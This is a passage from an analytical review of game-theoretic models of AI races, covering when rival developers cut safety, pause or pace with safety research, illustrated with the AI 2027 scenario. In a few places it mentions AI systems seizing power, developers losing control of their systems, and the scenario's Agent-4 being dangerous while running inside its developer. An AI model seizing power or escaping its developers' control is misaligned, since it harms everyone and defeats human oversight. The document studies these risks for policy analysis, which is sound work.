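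In the earlier example, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 chose a safety of 0.6. If donation enmity is 0.2 and firms pledge half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.28. The lead is then large enough for complete safety, and the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A pledge of about 45 per cent would have been enough for complete safety. The leader gives up some of its prize but no longer has to take risks to stay ahead of its rival.

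Bova and colleagues then ask when firms would sign. If firms decide before anyone knows who is ahead, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees complete safety. Each firm then compares its expected payoff from signing, 1 − d, with its payoff in an ordinary race. With two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 2, they would sign if donation enmity is no more than about 0.4. With five firms the limit is about 0.67, because the race is so dangerous that they would sign even if they liked the charities less than they like their rivals.

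If capabilities are already public, the limit is 1/(1 + s), where s is the safety the leader would otherwise choose. The limit is never below one half, so firms that signed early would usually still want the clause after learning their positions in the race. The exception is a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe anyway, which would give money away and gain nothing in return.

The model shows that firms may want such a clause, but not that anyone could enforce it. Bova and colleagues make it binding only once every competitor has signed, which stops firms from free-riding by refusing to sign. They acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The winner must also be able to divide the prize. OpenBrain could share its profits, but if its leaders fear DeepCent's victory because of who would then control the world, a pledge to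 share profits does little to reduce their enmity.

### Luck, and the loser's mistakes

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced the rule that the highest score always wins with a contest function that leaves room for luck. If k is a state's score, its chance of beating one rival is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a state wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 5 and 88 per cent if m is 10. As m goes to infinity, the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

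Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are generally more dangerous, and that decisiveness also determines whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Two states that know they are equally capable are under strong pressure to cut safety if the slightest advantage wins, but under much less if luck plays a large part. With private knowledge, safety changes more slowly as luck matters more. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

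Adding luck to the model also removes a strange feature of the original. With private knowledge and a µ of 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives two developers a risk of about 33 per cent even as enmity approaches zero, when they hardly care who wins. Their scores are so close that a tiny cut in safety changes the result. When the better score no longer guarantees a win, states with no enmity choose complete safety.

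Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow for the loser causing a disaster, as it might if both sides run dangerous tests during the race. Each state then takes less care, because it bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness. In the no-information case with an enmity of 0.9, if winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, each chooses a level of safety 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless it would have chosen the maximum in that case. This version is closer to *AI 2027*, where DeepCent's systems could go wrong whether or not DeepCent wins.

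Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical evidence is weaker than their mathematics. They cite the missile build-up of the late 1950s as a case of private information making a laggard reckless. The Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and American planners, who believed they were behind, built up quickly. But most of the build-up came after 1961, when the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. The paper also classes South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race that secrecy kept calm, although South Africa's six bombs left it far behind the superpowers.

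The atomic bomb better fits what Emery-Xu and colleagues say about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 American and British officials were much surer that a bomb would work, and the programme became larger, faster and less cautious. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would be useful early on but dangerous near the end. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness as fixed and known to all, so a state can't use their model to work out when openness has become dangerous.

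### Dividing the industry

Each developer in the precipice model starts with a level of capability that it can't increase. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety.

If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more developers usually mean more danger, but their reason was that the top two developers would be closer together. That effect depends on how capability is distributed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues base the conclusion on how firms spend, so it no longer depends only on assuming that capability is uniformly distributed.

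They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The expected value can't be negative in the precipice model, because the lowest payoff is 0, for a disaster.

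The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power would help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few firms, they can also make it safer, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. A government that restricted chips in an industry of two or three companies might therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain.

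Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a use for binding commitments. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. According to UChicago Harris, this could help explain why AI companies ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, since common rules would relieve the pressure on each of them. A public project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms. How much these measures would change the risk depends on quantities the one-shot models don't specify, including how long the dangerous period lasts, which Gan takes from a calibrated takeoff model.

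## When a shared catastrophe makes restraint the better choice

A pause by OpenBrain is credible in a scenario only if its leaders could expect to gain from it, which depends on what DeepCent would do. Several recent models cover this choice for two rivals who would both be ruined by a single catastrophe, with conflicting results. In one model, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, provided the catastrophe is bad enough, while in another, no catastrophe is bad enough to deter either rival.

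### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

The popular argument for racing is that if we don't build advanced AI, our rivals will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and disputes that framing. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) put the argument into a form that can be checked.

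Two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which diverts resources from reducing risk. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same strategy, each has a one-half chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled system, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

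Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by

G = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If the rival has chosen the baseline, accelerating also brings on the cost c. When G is larger than c, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, then G is 16, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16. When c is above 16, the baseline is the best reply to the baseline and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. So despite the report's title, the model only gives the condition under which the AI race would be a prisoner's dilemma, without establishing that it is one.

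Against a rival that is accelerating, c makes no difference. Both countries bear it anyway, so a country that also accelerates gains G at no extra cost. Restraint is therefore never the best reply to racing in this model, however large c is. A country that doesn't know what its rival will do has to weigh the two cases. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

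q × c > G

With G at 16 and c at 20, restraint is the better choice only if a country is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will also show restraint. If the catastrophe is worse and c is 160, the country needs to be only more than 10 per cent sure. A worse catastrophe reduces the trust that restraint requires, but it can't make restraint sensible for a country that is certain its rival won't show any.

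This depends on c being the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that acceleration by both may be more dangerous than acceleration by one. If the second country's acceleration adds more than G to the expected loss, restraint becomes the best reply even to a rival that races. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation to a similar game and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

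Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round. Until it arrives, countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Suppose each country sticks to one strategy throughout, and accelerating alone earns r more per round than shared restraint. Then shared restraint is stable only if c exceeds G by more than r × p/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, that is nine times r, so even a small commercial advantage from moving fast can outweigh a large danger when AGI is still far off. If careful development earns more, r is negative and a longer wait makes shared restraint easier to sustain. Careful development may earn more for countries whose customers want reliable systems, though this seems less likely for companies competing to release the next model.

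### Whether winning is worth it

The RAND model takes the value of winning as given. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons people give for racing also count against it. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, a race raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. They also expect a race to undermine liberal democracy, which is part of what the American side hopes to protect by winning.

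*Against racing to AGI* develops this objection by revising the payoffs in two steps. The numbers below are one side's payoffs, and only their order is meant to matter.

| Outcome | The case for racing | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

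The payoff when both sides race falls from 2 to 1 because racing raises several risks, and technical alignment research directly removes only one of them. Such research might stop an AI system from seizing power, but it wouldn't stop a frightened rival from starting a preventive war, or a small group from using an obedient system to take over. Racing also leaves less time for the research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability.

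The first revision still leaves a prisoner's dilemma, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The second revision reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because dominating a rival may require a lead of many generations of AI. The rival can also shrink that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, might create a large enough lead. But it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, and then the leader would not dominate its rival.

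With the final payoffs, racing is only weakly dominant, because it does better than restraint against a racing rival and equally well against a restrained one. The game would be a true stag hunt if racing alone were worth less than 3, the payoff from mutual restraint. The paper's own arguments seem to justify reducing the payoff from racing alone further, because a lone racer also takes risks with safety. If racing alone were worth 2.5, holding back would be the better choice for a side that thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

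*Against racing to AGI* also argues, without relying on that cut, that one side's racing may persuade the other that it has to race, while restraint may make the other less likely to do so. Even with the payoffs in the middle column, which form a prisoner's dilemma, holding back is better if it lowers the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90 to 50 per cent. This takes the argument outside the one-shot game. The paper takes no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because it considers such a rival unrealistic.

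### How bad the catastrophe has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be the better choice. Its model resembles that of Armstrong and colleagues, but it allows a catastrophe to be worse than losing the race. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, so a state gets nothing from a rival's safe win when W is 1.

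Each state either pauses or races. A catastrophe can happen only if the winner raced, in which case its safety is 0.85 and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. The paper bases the 15 per cent figure on expert surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 per cent gave disasters on this scale at least a 10 per cent chance.

If both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability

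1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a rival that pauses adds 0.15 to the lead. σ measures how much luck affects the result, and is the inverse of the decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all, but in its formulas one of the two states always wins.

Take two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.15. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its odds to 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73 per cent. Its expected payoff is then

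0.731 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.621 − 0.110C

This falls below 0.5 when C is above about 1.11. At that point, the gap between losing and catastrophe is slightly larger than the gap between winning and losing. Someone who thinks of the catastrophe as human extinction would probably set C much higher, while someone who thinks of subjugation by a rival as a kind of death might not.

If the rival is racing, a state that pauses still has a 27 per cent chance of winning, and everyone is safe if it does. Pausing is worth 0.269 − 0.110C and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better when C is above about 3.87. In the RAND model, no danger is large enough to make pausing better against a racing rival, because the rival's acceleration causes the harm even if the restrained country wins.

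When C is between 1.11 and 3.87, the two states are in a stag hunt. If C is 1.5, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival at least 69 per cent likely to pause, and if C is 2, the figure is 43 per cent. Both limits depend heavily on luck:

| σ | Odds of winning by racing alone | Pausing is the best reply to a pause if C is above | Pausing is the best reply to racing if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
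| 0.10 | 82% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.15 | 73% | 1.11 | 3.87 |
| 0.20 | 68% | 0.76 | 2.16 |

A smaller winner's advantage also favours restraint. With σ at 0.15, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the two limits to 0.47 and 2.41. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, pausing would be the best reply to a pause only when C was above 1.83, even though the model also reduces the speed advantage in proportion.

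A lead makes a pause easier for the state in front and harder for the one behind. If OpenBrain has the lead of 0.3 from the earlier example, with W at 1 and σ at 0.15, it should pause whatever DeepCent does, provided C is above 0.16. DeepCent has only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause but 27 per cent if it races alone, so it should race against a pausing OpenBrain unless C is above 2.71. Between these two values of C, OpenBrain would be right to pause and DeepCent would be right to exploit the pause. The paper calls this situation "Subversion", and it is an awkward case for a scenario writer.

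In this model, somebody still builds superintelligence after a mutual pause, and it is perfectly safe. This fits a temporary halt that gives researchers time to solve the safety problem, but not a permanent ban. If a 5 per cent risk remained after the pause, C would have to be above 1.31 instead of 1.11 for pausing to be the best reply to a pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that states' perception of C is rising. Its evidence includes a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but C in the model is relative to the value of winning, which governments may also have revised upwards. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's claim that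 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it, which would keep the perceived C low.

### How the catastrophe drops out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. Its model starts when two states are already close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets most of its value, V, while the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

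Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys when leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the state deploys once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8, S is 0, D is 10 and V is 3. The leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower expects to lose 2, so each state prefers to lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Raising D to 100 changes the expected losses to 18.6 and 20. The difference is still 1.4, so each state still prefers to lead.

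The paper calls the range in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example with D at 10, it runs from a V of 1.25, where leading becomes better than following, to 3.75, where deployment breaks even. With D at 100, the upper end rises to 26.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which states act against their own interests. For the same reason, the paper predicts that a "warning shot", a serious accident short of the worst, would not slow the race by itself.

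The catastrophe cancels out only if both states are equally safe. If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the risk of catastrophe becomes a reason to race. The advantage of leading rises by the harm from the catastrophe, D, times the difference in safety, which the paper calls the saviour premium. With D at 100, a state that puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent sees an extra 10 units of advantage in going first. If both states think their own system is safer, the one more worried about catastrophe may deploy sooner.

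The paper proposes two remedies. The first is a liability for the leader alone, which posts collateral in advance and forfeits it if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as a planner who counts both states' losses, the liability would have to be 2D, which no state or company could post if D is the loss from human extinction. A smaller liability would still delay deployment somewhat. The second remedy is sharing the prize, and an equal split would remove any advantage from going first. In the example, the follower's share would have to be 40 per cent when D is 10 and 49 per cent when D is 100.

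### What happens if one side waits

The two conclusions about deterrence come from different assumptions about what happens if a state holds back. In the suicide-region model, a state that doesn't deploy becomes the follower, so its rival deploys and the danger arises anyway. The model has no payoff for the case where neither deploys.

The risk of catastrophe can deter deployment again once the model includes the possibility that the rival holds back if this state does. Let q be the probability of that, and let a world in which nobody deploys be worth 0 to each state. If D is 10, waiting has an expected loss of 2 × (1 − q) and deploying has a loss of 0.6, so waiting is better when q is above 70 per cent. If D is 100, waiting is better when q is above 7 per cent. As in the RAND model, waiting is better when q multiplied by the expected cost of the catastrophe exceeds the gain from going first.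 A large enough catastrophe therefore deters deployment whenever q is above zero, but if q is zero, the expected cost of the catastrophe is the same whether this state waits or deploys, so its size doesn't affect the choice.

The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is therefore a stag hunt for any two states that could both hold back. The paper itself shows this with nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike expects to survive because its rival also fears retaliation, so the more destructive war would be, the more valuable a first strike must be before anyone launches it. The paper explains its disagreement with Abraham and colleagues in a similar way. They describe states that can still choose whether to start racing, whereas in the paper's model the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default.

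The models also differ in who causes the catastrophe:

| Model | What creates the danger | When restraint is best against a restrained rival | When restraint is best against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Acceleration by either country | c above G | Never |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.15 | Racing by the winner | C above 1.11 | C above 3.87 |
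| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Deployment by whoever goes first | Not modelled | Only if going first brings no gain |

To choose between them, a scenario writer needs evidence about the rival. Setting q to zero would be reasonable if DeepCent had a finished system, orders to deploy it and no way of checking what OpenBrain was doing, but it is harder to defend years earlier. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* argued that no real race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many frontier models were openly available. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote that paper, still hold in 2026 that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

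There is also some evidence against this. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute argued against a moratorium by citing the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is evidence of the company's ambitions, but weaker evidence of whether the Chinese government would let it continue if America had verifiably stopped.

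The assumption that only the winner's conduct matters needs separate support. It would hold if a safe first superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Otherwise, OpenBrain might win safely and DeepCent might still cause a catastrophe a few months later. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* lists this possibility among its limitations. The possibility weakens the case for pausing alone more than the case for pausing together, because a joint pause also restrains the state that would otherwise come second.

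Verification could raise q, but its effect depends on timing. If monitoring shows that DeepCent cannot deploy for a long time, OpenBrain can wait without becoming the follower, and the harm from a catastrophe again affects its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts the reverse near the end of the race, when a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with a share of the prize. DeepCent's two-month lag in *AI 2027* may already be too short for monitoring alone to make a pause safe.

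## Races in which developers watch each other and can pause

If a race takes place over time, OpenBrain can watch whether DeepCent slows down and adjust its own restraint in response, instead of having to guess in advance what DeepCent will do. It can also hold back a system it has already built until it understands the system better. In models that include these options, restraint is more often possible than in one-shot games, but there are also some new ways for a race to go wrong.

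### Waiting in order to learn

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper marked preliminary, models two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and can see the other's level. In every period, a state either waits or deploys a version no more capable than its knowledge allows. It then has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

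A state at level 3 can win without risk. Below that level, the most capable version a state can build is also the most dangerous. A state at level 2 can deploy a weaker version instead, which is safer but less likely to win. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, which represents enmity, as in the precipice model.

Waiting reduces a state's own risk because research continues in the meantime, but it also gives the rival time to catch up or win. Because of this trade-off, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a one-in-four chance of moving up in any period. The weaker version carries a 5 per cent risk for a state at level 2.

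Suppose deploying the most capable version has a 22 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which is enough to make both states wait. In four cases out of seven, the leader reaches level 3 before the laggard catches up, and wins safely. In the other three, the laggard catches up and both states deploy the weaker version, which carries a total disaster risk of about 9 per cent. The overall chance of disaster is therefore about 4 per cent.

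If safety research lowers the risk of the most capable version to 16 per cent, neither state waits any longer, the leader deploys at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 per cent. Safety improvements beyond that point reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying their most capable versions and can't become more reckless. Stafford and colleagues call the rise in risk-taking "risk compensation", and find it less of a problem when enmity is high, since bitter rivals tend to deploy dangerous versions anyway.

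They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that has drawn level can hope to win with a version it understands well. A state that is behind may have no chance of winning unless it gambles on its most capable version, which it will do if enmity is high and that version is likely enough to work. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard is too far behind to win by gambling, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger increases when it catches up.

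DeepCent is only two months behind and fears its rival, so it looks like the dangerous kind of laggard. In this model, other countries could lower the risk either by helping DeepCent catch up or by helping OpenBrain get so far ahead that DeepCent gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading that as general advice. They suggest that reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model, may work better.

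Two features limit how far the model fits *AI 2027*. In the model, danger comes only from deployment, whereas Agent-4 is already dangerous while running inside OpenBrain. The states also respond only to each other's current knowledge, so neither can promise to hold back as long as the other does. The model's results describe the safest equilibrium in each case, so real rivals could do worse.

### When a stop is final

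*Racing to Ruin* models two developers that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Each developer's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. A disaster would end both developers' profits. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading technology is, and it ends once both developers have stopped.

A developer that continues for a moment increases its future profits by some percentage, but risks losing all of them. If its rival has stopped for good, the developer should stop when the hazard rate of that loss exceeds the percentage rate at which its own progress raises its profits. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to find upper and lower bounds on how far the technology advances.

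The upper bound comes from considering a developer that is level with its rival and always believes, wrongly, that the rival is about to stop. It keeps going because it expects to pull ahead, until the hazard is so high that even this prospect isn't worth the risk. If two rational developers reach that point, either can stop safely, because the other will see it stop and have no reason to continue alone. Each knows this, so neither goes any further. The same argument applies to more than two developers.

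The lower bound is the point at which a developer would stop if its rival had never made any progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a developer's percentage gain from further progress is at least as large when its rival is more advanced, so a developer whose rival has made progress has at least as much reason to continue.

In one of their examples, two developers compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology. With technology levels x and y, the first earns

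e^(0.3x) × e^x / (e^x + e^y)

The hazard is 0.2 × e^(0.4t) when the leading technology is at level t. When the developers are tied, progress raises a developer's profit at a rate of 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from the larger prize and 0.5 from taking the rival's share. The upper bound is the technology level at which the hazard reaches 0.8. Taking share from each other doesn't raise the developers' combined profit, so together they would do best to stop when the hazard reaches 0.3.

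| Where the technology stops | Level reached | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping point | 1.01 | 22% |
| Lower bound | 1.91 | 44% |
| Upper bound | 3.47 | 78% |

So developers run at least twice the risk they would choose together, even when they can observe each other perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh also calculate an equilibrium in which one developer is expected to stop first. With this degree of rivalry, that developer waits until the upper bound, and both stop there. If either planned to stop sooner, the other would continue and take its customers.

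The bounds are closer together when developers compete through ordinary production costs. In another example, better technology lowers the cost of making a product and the hazard is constant at 0.5. Development stops between 0.51 and 0.59, and the chance of disaster is 23 to 25 per cent. The two developers would have had the highest joint payoff if neither had started, so competition can be harmful even when the range is narrow.

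These results hold only if the danger ends when development stops. If the danger continues at the level already reached, the developer compares the percentage gain in profits from further progress with a threshold, which is the increase in hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. For example, if the discount rate is 5 per cent and each further unit of technology adds 2 points to the hazard, a developer facing a current hazard of 5 per cent stops if progress raises profits by less than 20 per cent. At a current hazard of 35 per cent, it stops only if progress raises profits by less than 5 per cent. A higher level of danger therefore prolongs the race, because a developer that expects a disaster has little left to lose.

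Fudenberg and Koh also conjecture that stopping could embolden a rival if the second developer's technology adds to the danger. If OpenBrain stopped, only one dangerous project would remain, and DeepCent might race for longer because the risk was lower.

### When news travels slowly

DeepCent might not notice at once that OpenBrain has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a developer learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. Until then, the developer that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger its rival creates.

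In one worked example, a developer's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1, so a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster. From the start, the hazard is higher than the gain from progress, so developers with perfect information would stop immediately. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing 0.74.

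A developer that stops first loses 0.44 if its rival never notices, but gains nearly 9 if the rival quickly follows. Stopping first is worthwhile if the rival takes less than 15 units of time, on average, to notice. At an average delay of 15, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before a disaster, but the possible gain is large enough to justify stopping. If the average delay is longer, there is an equilibrium in which both developers race until a disaster happens, even though both are rational and would rather stop.

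With a shorter delay, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each developer would prefer to stop second, because the last to stop permanently keeps a small technological lead. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. The lead is limited by how long the first developer's stop goes unnoticed, while every moment of waiting puts both at risk. Neither waits long when the delay is short, and the average overshoot beyond the upper bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

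The 15 units are specific to this example and don't translate into months for OpenBrain. They depend on the technology being so dangerous that racing is almost worthless. The limit falls towards 5 as the hazard falls towards 0.5. At that hazard, a developer would no longer want to stop even if its rival had stopped.

### Rivals who may never stop

So far, each developer has been certain that its rival is rational. OpenBrain may instead suspect that DeepCent's leaders dismiss the danger and would keep going whatever they learned. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each developer is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. Neither developer knows whether the other is rational.

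Rational developers now have two ways to stop. They can stop together at the start, each trusting the other to do the same, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears the news. When news travels slowly, stopping together usually takes less trust than stopping first, because a rational rival has already stopped and the danger ends at once.

If the average delay is 2 units in the same example, there are three zones:

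- Below about 9 per cent trust (the probability that the rival is rational), every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 per cent, rational developers may stop immediately, but they may also race forever. Neither is willing to stop first if it expects the other to continue.
- Above 17 per cent, stopping first is worth the risk. If trust is 50 per cent, the chance that two rational developers race forever is at most 4 per cent.

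The percentages are low because racing is so unattractive when the hazard is 1. If the hazard is 0.55, the lowest zone ends at 44 per cent by the same formulas, and the middle zone disappears. Developers therefore need less trust in each other to stop work on a more dangerous technology, as in the stag hunts of the earlier models.

Better monitoring can't fully replace trust. Even with instant detection, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if the hazard is 1 and trust is below about 5 per cent. A developer that stopped would learn immediately that its rival was carrying on, but it couldn't restart or otherwise respond.

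### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* removes that restriction and also lets developers choose any speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. A hazard exists whenever the leading system is above the threshold that safety research can handle, even during a pause.

If A is a developer's capability and B is its rival's, its profit is

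e^(αA − βB)

α is the gain from its own progress and β, which is smaller, is the loss from its rival's. A disaster ends the profits of both. Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers care about nothing else, and note that restraint would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society.

Under pacing, developers that are level with each other advance along the safety threshold at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A developer that is behind races until it draws level, which adds no danger because only the leading system matters. Under racing, both developers always go at full speed.

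When two level developers race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. When they pace, profits grow at g times that rate. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth but also brings the hazard. If the hazard is lower than this added growth, which is the first cutoff, both developers do better by racing, and neither would keep to a pacing arrangement.

Above the first cutoff, both developers prefer that both pace, but one might still race if it expects its rival to. If it slows down while the rival races, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α from its own progress and doesn't slow the rival. This is worthwhile only if the hazard is above the second cutoff, (1 − g)α. The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β because developers harm each other by advancing, and slowing down avoids that harm only if the rival slows down too.

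The hazard may rise as capability pulls further ahead of safety, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. In their example, α is 2, β is 1, the discount rate r is 3 and g is 0.5:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
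| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | No | Yes |

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. Starting level with each other at the safety threshold, and measured per unit of current profit, the developers get

Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.40

Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1 / 2.9 = 0.345

Now suppose one developer is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the speed of safety research, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, and there is no danger until then. If both then race, the leader gets 0.340 from having slowed down, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get from racing all along. If both then pace, it gets 0.370. Whether slowing down is better for the leader than racing therefore depends on what it expects to happen after its rival catches up.

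A leader with a small lead risks little by slowing down to see whether its rival joins in. It loses about 0.005 if the rival keeps racing and gains 0.025 if the rival joins in, so it should try if it thinks the rival is at least 17 per cent likely to do so. A leader with a large lead has to give up more. If the lead is more than about 0.29, racing on is better than slowing down at once, even if the rival would certainly pace after catching up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, a lead made pausing easier, because a state that paused kept most of its advantage.

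Pacing also has to begin early. Suppose two level developers have already passed the threshold and face a constant hazard of 0.9. To pace, they must wait for safety to catch up while the danger continues and they gain no extra growth. If the wait would be longer than about 0.12 units of time, they do better by racing on, even though both would have preferred to pace from the start. OpenBrain's leaders may be in this position by September 2027, since a pause would leave Agent-4 running and safety research far behind.

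Faster safety research makes restraint easier. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the second cutoff from 1 to 0.8, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could backfire by making a dangerous version more attractive to deploy. In this model, it also lets developers who hold back grow faster. If the hazard instead rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1, because racing developers outpace safety so slowly that they face little danger.

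As long as the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, developers can also sustain pacing by agreeing to race forever if any of them stops pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works if and only if each developer prefers pacing together to racing together. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

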